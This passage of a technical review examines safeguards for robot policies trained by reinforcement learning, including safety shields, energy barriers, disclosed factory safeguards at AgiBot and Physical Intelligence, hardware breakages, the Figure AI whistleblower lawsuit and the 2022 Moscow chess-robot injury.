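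Checking each whole action in advance, including a stop at the end, and replacing any action that failed the check cut the shield's interventions to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss of performance. This held whether the replacement was a random action that passed the check or a nearby safe one. Deducting reward whenever the shield acted worked less well. In a simulated navigation task, a deduction of 0.01 had no effect, while 0.1 made the policy avoid the shield but perform worse at the task. Constrained reinforcement learning with a limit on interventions failed to produce a useful policy for the arm. The researchers also ran the trained policies on a real Schunk arm near a person, but they published only a video of this and no measurements.

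#### Shielding a policy after training

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) applied a similar reachability check to policies trained by imitation without a shield. Their filter, PACS, slows or stops the arm but keeps it on the policy's path. The policies receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give them unfamiliar inputs.

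In a task where the robot sorted blocks beside a person, PACS succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 43% for a filter that steers the arm away from people. The filter did worse because steering often took the arm to positions that the demonstrations had not covered.

Across 120 attempts at sorting, handover and feeding, PACS kept the arm within its limits, and the success rate was about the same as without the filter. Every attempt without PACS broke a limit. The feeding task had an energy limit of 0.001 J to protect the eye, which would restrict a 4 kg arm to 22 mm/s. The scored feeding attempts used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and the researchers then demonstrated the task on a real person.

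A shield alone does not make a task learnable. In Human-Robot Gym, where the shield was always active, policies mastered reaching and picking up objects but failed to learn to take an object from a moving person.

### ContactRL: gentle contact as a reward

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an easier handover, in which a UR3e arm has to pick up a small object, such as a screw, from an open palm. Some contact with the skin is hard to avoid. The team trained the policy in simulation, with a flat 0.5 kg plate as the hand.

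The policy earns 500 points when the gripper makes contact, and until then it loses points for distance. Other terms encourage smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand. The force term has separate formulas for forces above and below a limit of 50 N, but both simplify to

r_force = 50 − F

so nothing special happens at 50 N. The term has a weight of 2. A 10 N touch therefore adds 80 points and a 60 N blow deducts 20, which hardly matters beside a bonus of 500. The force would have to reach 300 N to cancel the bonus.

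The force term was nevertheless effective in simulation. A policy trained with only the reaching reward exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 N.

Mulkana and colleagues report a success rate for ContactRL of 87.7% in the abstract and 87.17% in the results table. Two constrained learning algorithms reached 33% and 56%. The better of them had the same 0.2% violation rate as ContactRL, so ContactRL was more successful but not safer. The paper also counts a single violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%.

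#### The energy barrier

Because the reward guarantees nothing, the researchers added a *control barrier function* when they ran the policy. This is a quantity h that is positive while the robot is within its limits. The controller may let h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so that it never becomes negative. ContactRL uses the unused part of an energy budget:

h = E_max − ½mv²

With a kinetic energy limit of 0.30 J and a mass of 0.93 kg, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.30/0.93) = 0.80 m/s. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the code keeps the direction and reduces the speed to 0.80 m/s. The system doesn't need to track people, because the same limit applies everywhere.

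Mulkana and colleagues state that the barrier keeps the contact force below 50 N, but this doesn't follow from the numbers. At the ISO contact model's hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force of a 0.30 J blow to a hand resting on a table would peak at √(2 × 0.30 × 75,000) ≈ 212 N. If the hand can recoil, the peak would be about 133 N. Both are well above 50 N, though below the 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a blow to the hand.

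The 0.93 kg mass is also doubtful, since it is roughly the weight of the gripper alone. If the arm's effective mass were 4 kg, its kinetic energy at 0.80 m/s would be 1.3 J, more than four times the budget. The barrier depends only on the gripper's speed, so it does not protect someone from being hit by the arm's elbow.

#### Twelve people's palms

In the real trials, the arm took five different objects from the palms of 12 healthy volunteers, with the hand in two positions and three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 360 handovers. The force measured perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 N in all trials, below 7 N in 95% of them, and below 3 N in most.

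The paper gives no speeds for these handovers. In the ISO contact model, a gripper with a mass of 0.93 kg would produce 10 N on a free hand at about 0.06 m/s, so the arm was probably moving far below its 0.80 m/s limit when it made contact. If so, the forces were low because the policy approached slowly, and the barrier had little effect at the moment of contact.

The volunteers may have helped too, since the researchers had told them to act cautiously and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. In separate reaching tests, the arm missed its target by more than 1 cm half the time. The sensor may also have missed part of any brief impact. It sits between the arm and the gripper, so it does not register the part of the force that slows the gripper.

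### A proof and 360 clean trials

If each handover has the same independent probability p of exceeding 10 N, the chance of 360 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.8%, so the trials rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. At 200 handovers a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean more than one failure a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

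The trials were not fully independent, because each volunteer took part in 30 of them and a careful person is likely to be careful every time. In the extreme case where the outcome depends only on the person, the experiment amounts to 12 clean trials, and the upper bound rises to 22%. The result also applies only to this policy, so further training would require a new set of trials.

SARA shield's proof covers any policy and an unlimited number of movements, but only as long as its assumptions hold.

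| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system locates every body part within a known error and delay | Someone reaches in from behind a shelf |
| Nobody approaches at more than 1.6 m/s | A person stumbles or makes a sudden grab |
| The arm follows its path and brakes as planned | The load is heavier than the controller's settings |
| People do not move into the arm in a way that hurts them | Someone turns round and swings a hand into it |
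| The shapes of the tool and surroundings match the model | The robot picks up a knife, or someone moves a bench |
| The energy thresholds prevent injury | Human skin is more fragile than the test material |

Some of these failures could be serious. If a hand moving at 1.6 m/s meets an arm coming the other way at the permitted 0.48 m/s, they collide at a relative speed of 2.08 m/s. The energy calculated from that speed is nearly 19 times the figure the shield checked. The assumed top speed for people is also partly the designer's choice. The 2022 version used 2 m/s and SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s, although both papers cite the same standard.

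*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says of such guarantees in general that they "remain conditional on the contact and injury models". Some filters that use a barrier function still allow many collisions. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added such a filter to a pretrained policy to keep a simulated arm away from moving objects. The filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm and estimated the objects' positions from camera images. Collisions fell from 66% to 27% of attempts.

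For a robot that keeps learning, the proof has a practical advantage over counting trials because engineers can test the braking distance, the tracking error and the contact energy separately, and those results remain valid when the policy changes. These tests also have statistical limits, since the force gauge recorded only 100 contacts.

Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield certifiable, but certification would also require the tracking system and computer to meet the reliability levels that ISO 10218 sets for safety functions. The experiments used a laboratory motion-capture system.

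## Reinforcement learning on factory lines: which safeguards have been disclosed

Researchers measured force or energy in the handover and collision tests of the previous section, but companies that put learned policies on production lines mostly publish output and success rates. Two of these companies, AgiBot and Physical Intelligence, have described reinforcement learning on real arms in a factory setting. AgiBot used it at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, and Physical Intelligence trained robots to assemble chocolate boxes.

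### 13,096 insertions in a laboratory

*Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Luo, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021), an older laboratory study, gives more safety detail than either company does. A KUKA arm learned to insert a waterproof connector, a USB plug and a D-sub plug into a standard test board. People gave demonstrations and occasionally corrected the arm during training. The trained policies succeeded in 99.8% of 13,096 trials, including trials with the socket moved and turned by 45 degrees.

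The rows of the results table add up to 23 failures, all with the USB plug, although the stated total implies 27. The researchers attributed most failures to a loose metal part inside the USB socket, which shifts under hard contact, and planned to look for a gentler policy. The reward depended only on the tool's final pose, so an insertion that bent a pin could still have earned full reward.

An impedance controller kept the arm compliant, and an attempt ended if the tool left its workspace. Two harder tasks had further safeguards. When the arm searched for a keyhole with a metal key, the attempt also ended if force or torque passed a limit, which the paper does not give. When the arm plugged an HDMI cable into a moving socket, the permitted actions started small and grew as the policy became more reliable, because an untrained policy allowed high speeds might damage the equipment.

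After 12 hours of training, the arm completed all 1,637 HDMI tests, averaging 1.09 seconds each, close to the 1.04 seconds of two human participants. Widening the action range as the policy becomes more reliable protects equipment early in training, but a policy that inserts the plug reliably and roughly would also be allowed to move faster.

The study left safety off its list of criteria for industrial use, on the grounds that a suitable compliant controller can provide it over the last inch of an insertion. This is a fair argument for the connector, but it does not cover collisions involving the robot's elbow or a person's hand.

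### AgiBot and Longcheer

Jianlan Luo, the first author of that study and of SERL, is now chief scientist at AgiBot. AgiBot (2025) announced in November that its reinforcement learning system was running on a pilot line at Longcheer, and called this the first application of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the company claims that robots learn new skills in tens of minutes and then complete 100% of their tasks over extended operation.

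The article doesn't give the number of attempts or hours, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from the 100% figure. It also gives no details of the task. It calls the line "active" but elsewhere says the validation took place under "near-production conditions", which is a weaker claim.

Ubergizmo (2025), a technology blog, reports that AgiBot's robot retrains only when the product or its surroundings change. If so, the policy stays fixed during normal production, but a blog is weak evidence for such an important safeguard.

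Five months later, AGIBOT (2026), as the company now writes its name, announced that several of its G2 robots were working on Longcheer's tablet production lines. They pick up tablets, place them in test fixtures with millimetre accuracy and sort out the defective ones. AGIBOT lists reinforcement learning among its methods, alongside "simulation-based validation", but does not say whether the learning took place on real arms or whether this task was the one in the pilot.

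The company reports a success rate of over 99%, up to 310 units an hour, and more than 140 hours of cumulative operation with less than 4% lost to downtime. One operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, which allows at most 190 operations an hour, so the 310 units must come from more than one robot or from handling more than one tablet per operation.

At 310 units an hour, a 1% failure rate would mean about three failures an hour, or 30 in a shift of 3,000 units. Some of these might leave a tablet crooked in its fixture, and a person would have to reach in. AGIBOT describes human intervention as minimal but publishes no count.

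In mid-2026, AgiBot broadcast the Longcheer robots live for six days. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports a success rate close to 100%. A live broadcast makes a long breakdown harder to hide, but viewers cannot see contact forces.

AGIBOT says the robots work alongside people. The Hong Kong newspaper report *智元機器人第1.5萬台機械人量產 具身智能逐步邁向真實場景* (信報) describes the G2 as a 185 kg wheeled robot with two seven-joint arms, force control, and three fisheye cameras and two lidars (laser distance sensors) that monitor its surroundings in every direction. The report does not explain how far away the robot detects a person, or whether it then slows or stops.

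The missing speed limit matters a lot at that weight, because under the ISO contact model described earlier, the limit would be only about 0.31 m/s if the whole robot rolled into someone's chest.

### π∗0.6: learning between batches of boxes

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. At the factory, two arms had to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and place it in a crate within ten minutes.

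In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the model in rounds. In each round, three robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 in which a remote operator made corrections. (An appendix calls the 600 attempts "demonstrations", apparently by mistake.) They then retrained the model on all the data before the next round. The model therefore did not change while the robots worked, and engineers could in principle test each new version before installing it.

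The training method, RECAP, uses a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Each step costs one point, and failure costs a large number of points. To judge an action, RECAP computes its *advantage*:

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V_later − V_now

where V is the predicted future reward. Suppose the network expects 1,000 more steps now and 900 more after the next 50. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. RECAP labels actions above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative. The policy learns from both kinds, and when it runs the robot, the software asks it for positive ones.

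No term in this reward measures force. A hard shove that saves time would count as a good action unless a human rater later marked the attempt as a failure. RECAP also labels every human correction as positive, so it cannot discard poor corrections as HIL-SERL can. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the operators' corrections are always good.

One setting lets engineers strengthen the preference for positive actions after training, but the researchers found that high values can produce overly aggressive motions. They kept the setting moderate and relied mostly on the threshold instead. A factory could fix the setting in advance, but this would not cap speed or force.

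In Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the robots succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling after two rounds, and completed twice as many boxes per hour as before. Most failures were timeouts, which do not necessarily cause harm. The robots also assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates without interruption.

The only safeguard the paper describes is the operator's ability to take over. It reports no contact forces, speed limits, workspace bounds or collision counts. The arms receive target joint positions 50 times a second, and the paper does not explain how compliantly the low-level controller follows them. Compliance matters because a stiff position controller can press very hard on an obstacle, as the first section explained.

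Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small policy that learns to adjust a large model's actions while the robot practises a delicate step, such as plugging in a network cable. Training on the cable took two hours, including 15 minutes of robot data. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 146 when a human operated the arms.

The small policy is trained to stay near the large model's action, but no limit enforces this. The company suggests that such learning could run during deployment but names no factory where it does. It also gives no forces for the faster insertions. If the plug reached the socket twice as fast, the peak force on the rim would double.

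### The Mercedes-Benz trial and other robots in the 2026 news

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apptronik humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

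It is unconfirmed whether reinforcement learning was used in training the robot. The model type doesn't settle this, because vision-language-action models can be trained by copying demonstrations, as π0 was, or with reinforcement learning as well, as π∗0.6 was. The 96% success rate is therefore useful for comparing task success but is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

Google also released a safety test with the model, consisting of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. 凤凰网 points out that the 99.5% score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5. The test measures semantic safety, which is the choice of a sensible action, and does not measure how hard a robot's hand presses on a bracket or a person.

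AgiBot's G2 is spreading to other plants. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) reports that the first robots are loading and unloading trays on a chip-testing floor in Shanghai, and its *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) describes plans for dozens more at Lens Technology's smartphone test stations. The robot is the same as at Longcheer and the work is similar, but this does not show that AgiBot used the same training method.

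### Disclosed safeguards

The table covers the laboratory study and the two factory projects with confirmed reinforcement learning. "Not given" means the published accounts contain no details of the safeguard, though it may still exist.

| Safeguard | 2021 insertion study | AgiBot at Longcheer | π∗0.6 box assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fencing | Not given | Not given, robots work alongside people | Not given |
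| Force limit | Compliant controller, cut-off in the key task | Force control, no limit given | Not given |
| Speed limit | Action range widened gradually in the HDMI task | Not given | Not given |
| Workspace bounds | Attempt ends outside the workspace | Not given | Not given |
| Human takeover | Occasional corrections in training | "Minimal human intervention", no details | Remote operator during data collection |
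| Stop near people | Not given | Cameras and lidars, response not given | Not given |
| Fixed policy | When tested at new socket positions | Reportedly between product changes | Between training rounds |

A customer or safety inspector may well have seen more than has been published. Makers of conventional robot cells seldom publish their force measurements either. But retraining can change how a robot moves, so outsiders have more reason to ask which limits still apply afterwards.

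### Keeping safety functions out of the policy's reach

Robot makers keep certified safety functions separate from the learning software so that the software cannot loosen them. The policy typically runs on its own computer and sends motion targets to the robot's controller. A separate safety system compares the arm's measured motion with fixed limits and stops the arm if it exceeds one, whichever program sent the command.

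Universal Robots' e-Series, which includes the UR3e used for SHaRe-RL, is a typical example. The integrator sets limits on tool speed, force, stopping distance and joint positions, and can add planes that the arm may not cross. These settings have protections that SERL's clip lacks. A password protects them, the program that moves the arm cannot change them, and the controller displays a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings, so that staff can notice if someone has altered a limit.

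This separation suits a factory that retrains often. After installing a new policy, staff can confirm that the checksum has not changed. They can also run a script that commands the arm past each limit and check that the arm stops.

Connector pins still need a tighter force limit in the ordinary control software. If that limit failed, the arm might ruin a circuit board, but the certified limits would still restrain it.

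Neither AGIBOT's statement nor Amin and colleagues' paper describes such a separation. The main uncertainty about the G2 is what processes the camera and lidar signals. A conventional safety controller could use the lidars to stop the robot at a set distance, but if a neural network decides when to stop, the network is performing a safety function.

### Success rates are not safety data

A success rate does not measure safety, because a robot can fail safely by running out of time, as in most of π∗0.6's failures, or strike a fixture and still complete the task.

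Data on human intervention are more informative. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that a robot from the company Ultra packed a warehouse customer's orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy, supported by a remote intervention team. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The model learned by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The figure does not show whether the operators intervened to prevent collisions or to straighten parcels.

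AgiBot and Physical Intelligence have published no force or collision data for their reinforcement learning projects in factories. AgiBot has published no intervention counts for Longcheer either. Physical Intelligence gives the number of attempts that included corrections, but not how often operators stepped in during each attempt or why. Both companies can clearly record such events. A research dataset AgiBot released in 2026 includes failed attempts, disturbances and human interventions.

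A production line could quickly supply strong evidence about whether a force limit holds. At 310 units an hour, Longcheer's 140 hours would cover about 43,000 tablets. If the robots had logged the peak force for each placement and none had exceeded a stated limit, AgiBot could conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below about one in 14,000, provided that the placements were independent and the policy had not changed.

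## Injuries, near misses and damage: cases in which safeguards fell short

No collision data are available from the factory projects, so evidence of failed safeguards comes from laboratory papers that mention broken parts, a former safety engineer's lawsuit against a robot maker, and news agency reports of an injury at a chess tournament. In these cases, policies trained by reinforcement learning wore out or broke robot hands, but none of these policies is known to have injured a person.

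### OpenAI's Shadow hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a five-fingered Shadow hand to turn a block in its palm. The policy learned entirely in simulation, which spared the real hand the random movements of early training, but the hand still broke repeatedly during tests.

Twenty motors moved the hand by pulling on tendons. About 12 times a second, the policy chose a new target angle for each joint. As safeguards, fixed code clipped each target to the joint's valid range and smoothed the commands with a moving average to avoid abrupt changes that could harm the robot.

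Neither the limits on joint range nor the smoothing of commands limits the load on a joint. A joint can be overloaded in the middle of its range, and smoothing only delays a large command. If each new command has a weight of 0.3 in the average, the smoothed command reaches 83% of a sustained change after five commands, or 0.4 seconds.

The vertical wrist joint broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. The policy also tended to drop the block while tilting this joint down. The researchers therefore trained another version with the joint locked, which managed a median of 28.5 turns in a row on the real hand, compared with 13 for the original. The difference is uncertain because each version had only ten trials, but the hand could clearly still do the task without its riskiest motion.

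Andrychowicz and colleagues call hardware breakage one of the project's key challenges but do not count the breakages. Repairs took time and often changed how the hand behaved.

A year later, the same laboratory used an improved Shadow hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) explain that they manually set each motor's maximum torque to the lowest value at which the hand still reliably reached its commanded positions. This prevented breakages better than their automated methods of choosing the limits, so the automated limits had probably allowed more torque than the hand needed.

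The team also strengthened the hardware. A larger pulley at the wrist more than tripled the life of the tendon there, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. New monitoring software could detect a breaking tendon while the hand was running. The paper does not separate the effect of the torque limits from that of the stronger parts.

Hardware changes can also affect how well a policy performs. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy on the modified hand, its average fell from 18.8 turns in a row to 4.0, although the policy had not changed. A policy's contact forces may change too, so a laboratory that measures them should repeat the measurement after a major repair.

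### Burnt cables and loose fingers

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, taught a similar skill to an Allegro hand, a cheaper model with four fingers. They also trained their policy in simulation, and they smoothed its commands with a filter, so they describe its movements as very gentle. The ribbon cables between the finger joints still sometimes broke or burned, which disabled the joints, and in one test smoke came out of the hand.

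The researchers lowered the filter's setting from 0.15 in training to 0.1 on the real hand to protect it. If the filter updates with each of the policy's 30 commands a second, the hand takes about 0.32 seconds instead of 0.21 to make 63% of a commanded change.

That reduces sudden jerks, but it does not limit how long a motor keeps pushing. Heat in a cable grows with the square of the current, so a motor that pushes twice as hard heats its cable about four times as fast. If heat damaged the cables, a cut-off based on current or temperature would address this directly, but the cables may also have worn through from repeated bending. As a remedy, the team let the hand rest for a few hours after 10 to 15 trials, and replaced cables and tightened screws as needed.

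Friction from grip tape, left on the palm from another project, made the problem worse. The cube often stuck, and the fingers then pushed at it aggressively, even though the policy had not changed. The researchers removed the tape from the palm.

Most of the trials by Handa and colleagues ran with a loose wire in the thumb, and the policy often succeeded anyway. This is a sign of robustness, as they say, but when a policy compensates for a failing joint, people who watch only the success rate can miss the failure. This is a good reason to monitor the hardware separately, as OpenAI did.

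The LEAP hand, another low-cost model, had similar trouble in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026). The researchers restricted the range of several joints and capped the speed below the hardware's maximum, but the fingers still loosened with repeated use, and the joint at the base of the thumb deformed noticeably. The researchers had to 3D-print reinforcements because limits on angle and speed do not prevent this kind of fatigue.

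The connection to the hand also dropped many messages in both directions. This affects safety as well as performance, because a controller that misses a message may keep pushing towards an old target. A limit that runs on the main computer also depends on the cable to the motors, so it can fail when messages are lost.

Few laboratories publish a breakage rate, but *All the Feels* (2022), which introduces a 3D-printed hand called the D'Manus, reports five breakages in over 10,000 hours of use, or about one per 2,000 hours. That total covers various versions of the hand in three places. With only five breakages, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 860 hours to one per 6,200, assuming they occur at random.

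The paper also cites one copy of the hand that ran for over 400 hours without breaking as evidence of reliability. At one breakage per 2,000 hours, a hand has an 82% chance of lasting 400 hours, so that record adds little. The breakage rate is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the paper leaves learning dexterous skills with the hand's touch sensors to future work.

### Damage while a robot is learning

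The policies for the Shadow and Allegro hands had finished training before they ran on the hardware. Training on a real machine adds many hours of movement, much of it clumsy.

In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024), reinforcement learning ran directly on a soft manipulator. The researchers made each run twice as long as the last, going from about 16,000 steps to 33,000 and then 66,000. The next run was meant to last 131,000 steps, but the hardware failed after 10,714. By then the machine had been active for 7.25 days, at about five seconds per step. The policy could choose only from predefined sweeping motions. This restriction did not prevent the failure, though it may have delayed it.

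Wear can reduce a robot's performance long before anything breaks. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of lessons from Google's experiments, reports that worn fingers reduced the performance of the best policy from the first arm farm by 5% after as few as 800 grasps on one robot. That farm made over 800,000 grasp attempts with at most 14 arms at a time, so each arm averaged at least 57,000 if the same arms ran throughout. An arm could therefore have reached this level of wear in the first 2% of its work.

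According to the review, exploration can also damage an arm that never hits anything. Adding independent random noise to each command makes the arm jerk, which can harm the gearbox and motors. Filtering the commands or using noise that changes gradually helps. Force caps at the tool do not prevent this damage, because the load arises inside the arm.

The review includes information about collisions that the original papers on the arm farms left out. It recommends a force sensor at the wrist to stop the arm if it hits an object missing from the robot's geometric model. It describes large grasping projects, including Google's, as relying on a compliant arm, such a sensor, or both.

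In *The Open Ant* (2026), a legged robot wore holes in its feet while learning to move. Gripper pads on a robot arm can wear in the same way. Training then continues on a machine that is slowly changing, and any force or friction measured on the first day becomes less accurate.

#### When the sensor behind the limit is wrong

Some safeguards fail together because they depend on the same measurement. *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023) describes a single motor that pushes through a spring, with six separate protections so that it could learn unattended. If the joint's position sensor loses its calibration, the model, the emergency stop limits and the boundaries for learning are all wrong by the same amount.

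An error of five degrees at the shoulder of a 60 cm arm would move the tool about 5 cm from where the software places it. A workspace box would shift too, so the controller would detect no violation. The researchers concluded that the best response was to cut the power and recalibrate the sensor before resuming training. With these protections, the motor learned for 12 hours overnight with no operator present. A second sensor or a mechanical stop would cover the same fault without relying on anyone to notice it.

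#### Crushed berries and a foam block

Grippers can also ruin what they hold. *DexSkin* (2025), which introduces a touch-sensitive skin for grippers, describes a policy that learned from demonstrations and crushed the berries it picked up. The researchers suspect that the demonstrators could not feel how hard the gripper was squeezing.

The researchers kept the original policy fixed and used reinforcement learning on the real robot to train a second network, which adjusted the policy's commands using signals from the skin. The combined policy damaged far fewer berries. But it had only learned to grip gently, and nothing in the method limits its grip force. SERL's clip would not limit it either, because a separate motor usually closes the gripper.

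*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) describes a soft robot that lifts large objects with its arms and chest. Without a sense of touch, it held some of them too tightly. Many of what the paper calls hardware failures happened when the robot jammed against itself while approaching an object. The term may refer to failed trials on the real robot rather than broken parts. In either case, the robot lacked a check for collisions between its own parts.

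One way to avoid damage is to practise on something soft. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a real Shadow hand learned by pressing a foam block with an attached force sensor. In the test for fragile objects, an attempt ended with a penalty once the impact force exceeded 3 N.

The type of exploration bonus also mattered. One version of the algorithm gave a bonus for movements whose force penalty it had predicted badly, and it quickly learned to touch gently. Another gave the bonus for any outcome it had predicted badly, so the hand kept trying new movements and struggled to learn the task. Fewer unnecessary movements should also reduce wear, but the 3 N limit, like CHEQ's, acts only after the force has exceeded it.

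### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI is a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims it rejected several proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

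One of the complaint's two physical allegations concerns impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that the robot produced more than enough force to fracture a human skull. If so, the force was far above the 130 N that ISO/TS 15066 allowed for clamping a skull.

A force reading is hard to interpret without knowing the robot's speed, the shape of the part that struck and the stiffness of the measuring instrument. A court could check these if the test records survive. The tests may have used speeds that the robot would not reach near people, in which case the readings show how hard the robot could hit if its speed limits failed.

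The other allegation is that a robot gashed the steel door of a refrigerator. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), which appears to reprint a CNBC report, gives the size of the gash as a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm). *Figure AI's Robot Cover-Up*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives three-quarters of an inch (about 19 mm). The smaller figure has the better source. It is unclear whether the number refers to the gash's depth or its length. Even an exact measurement would not reveal the force, since a sharp edge can cut sheet metal with much less force than a padded hand would need to dent it.

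Gruendel's lawyers say he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports that Figure dismissed him in September, days after one such complaint. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would disprove the allegations in court.

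These reports appeared within days of the filing, before a court could have tested either side's account. Although they are good evidence that Gruendel made the allegations, they are weak evidence for the truth of them. Gruendel was well placed to see test results, but both Gruendel and the company have a stake in the outcome.

It is also unclear what controlled the robot when it hit the refrigerator. Figure has described its manipulation software, Helix, as a model that learned from human operators' demonstrations, and it has used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach its robots to walk. But a conventional program, a remote operator or a faulty motor could also have moved the arm, so the incident cannot be counted as a failure of reinforcement learning.

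According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel claims to have found in the first week that Figure had "no formal safety procedures" and no system for reporting incidents. This allegation is the most relevant to other companies. Without a reporting system, a robot could hit several objects and a person in the same month without anyone noticing a pattern. Figure also hopes to sell robots for homes, which ISO 10218 does not cover, so its own tests and records would matter more there.

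### The Moscow chess robot

In July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger during a match at the Moscow Chess Open. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to make a move. Four adults rushed in to help. Freeing the finger took about 15 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2022).

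The main safeguard was a rule that players had to wait until the robot had finished its turn. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the boy had hurried. Lazarev also said that the robot's operators had apparently overlooked some flaws (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). Sergei Smagin, another chess official, told a Russian news agency that the boy had probably broken the safety rules under time pressure (The Moscow Times, 2022).

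The officials' explanation is plausible, but it does not excuse the design. A child who is short of time will sooner or later reach for the board too early, and a rule against doing so is not an adequate safeguard if one early reach can break a finger. ISO 10218's principle of planning for foreseeable misuse fits this case well, although the standard does not apply to a public tournament.

A sensor above the board could have helped by stopping the arm whenever a hand was present. Keeping the arm and the child apart by distance alone would be awkward. The illustrative calculation for speed and separation monitoring gave a minimum distance of about 1 m, roughly twice the width of a chessboard, so the arm would have to stay still until the child sat back.

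A weak gripper would be simpler. Holding a 50 g chess piece takes only about 0.8 N from each side if the coefficient of friction is 0.3, and even ten times that force would be a gentle pinch. The arm's downward push would need its own limit, because it can break a finger trapped between the gripper and the board even when the gripper isn't squeezing.

The 15 seconds point to another gap. An emergency stop normally halts a machine, but a gripper that halts while closed keeps holding whatever is inside it. The bystanders needed a way to open the gripper, such as a release button or fingers that a person can pull apart. Anyone who resets objects by hand for a learning robot needs the same. Before training starts, the operator should know how to free a trapped hand as well as how to stop the arm.

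A locked gate protects everyone outside the cell, but someone may have to go inside to clear a jam or replace a worn part. That person is then enclosed with a robot that could move if someone else restarts it or if it was only waiting for a signal. Laboratories where people reset objects by hand need a stop that the person inside controls and nobody else can override.

Smagin said that this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people, and Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger* quotes him as calling the robot "absolutely safe". Estimating the injury risk would also require knowing how many moves the robot made, how often a hand was in the way, and how many fingers it touched without breaking them. If players nearly always waited their turn, the robot's response to a player who did not wait had hardly ever been tested.

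None of these accounts indicates that the arm had learned its movements by reinforcement learning. The robot had been playing in public for 15 years by 2022, so it dates from well before the systems described in the earlier sections. There is a video of the injury, and the organisers confirmed it. The explanation is less certain, because most of the coverage repeats the same few statements from chess officials.

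### How many cases involved reinforcement learning

| Case | What controlled the robot | Harm | Strength of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow hand, 2018 | Policy from reinforcement learning in simulation | Repeated breakages, mostly at the wrist | First-hand, but no count |
| Allegro hand, 2022 | Policy from reinforcement learning in simulation | Broken and burnt cables | First-hand, with photographs |
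| Soft manipulator, 2024 | Reinforcement learning on the machine itself | Hardware failure after 7.25 days | First-hand, with running time |
| Figure AI, 2025 | Unclear | Alleged gash in a refrigerator door | Allegation in a lawsuit, which the company disputes |
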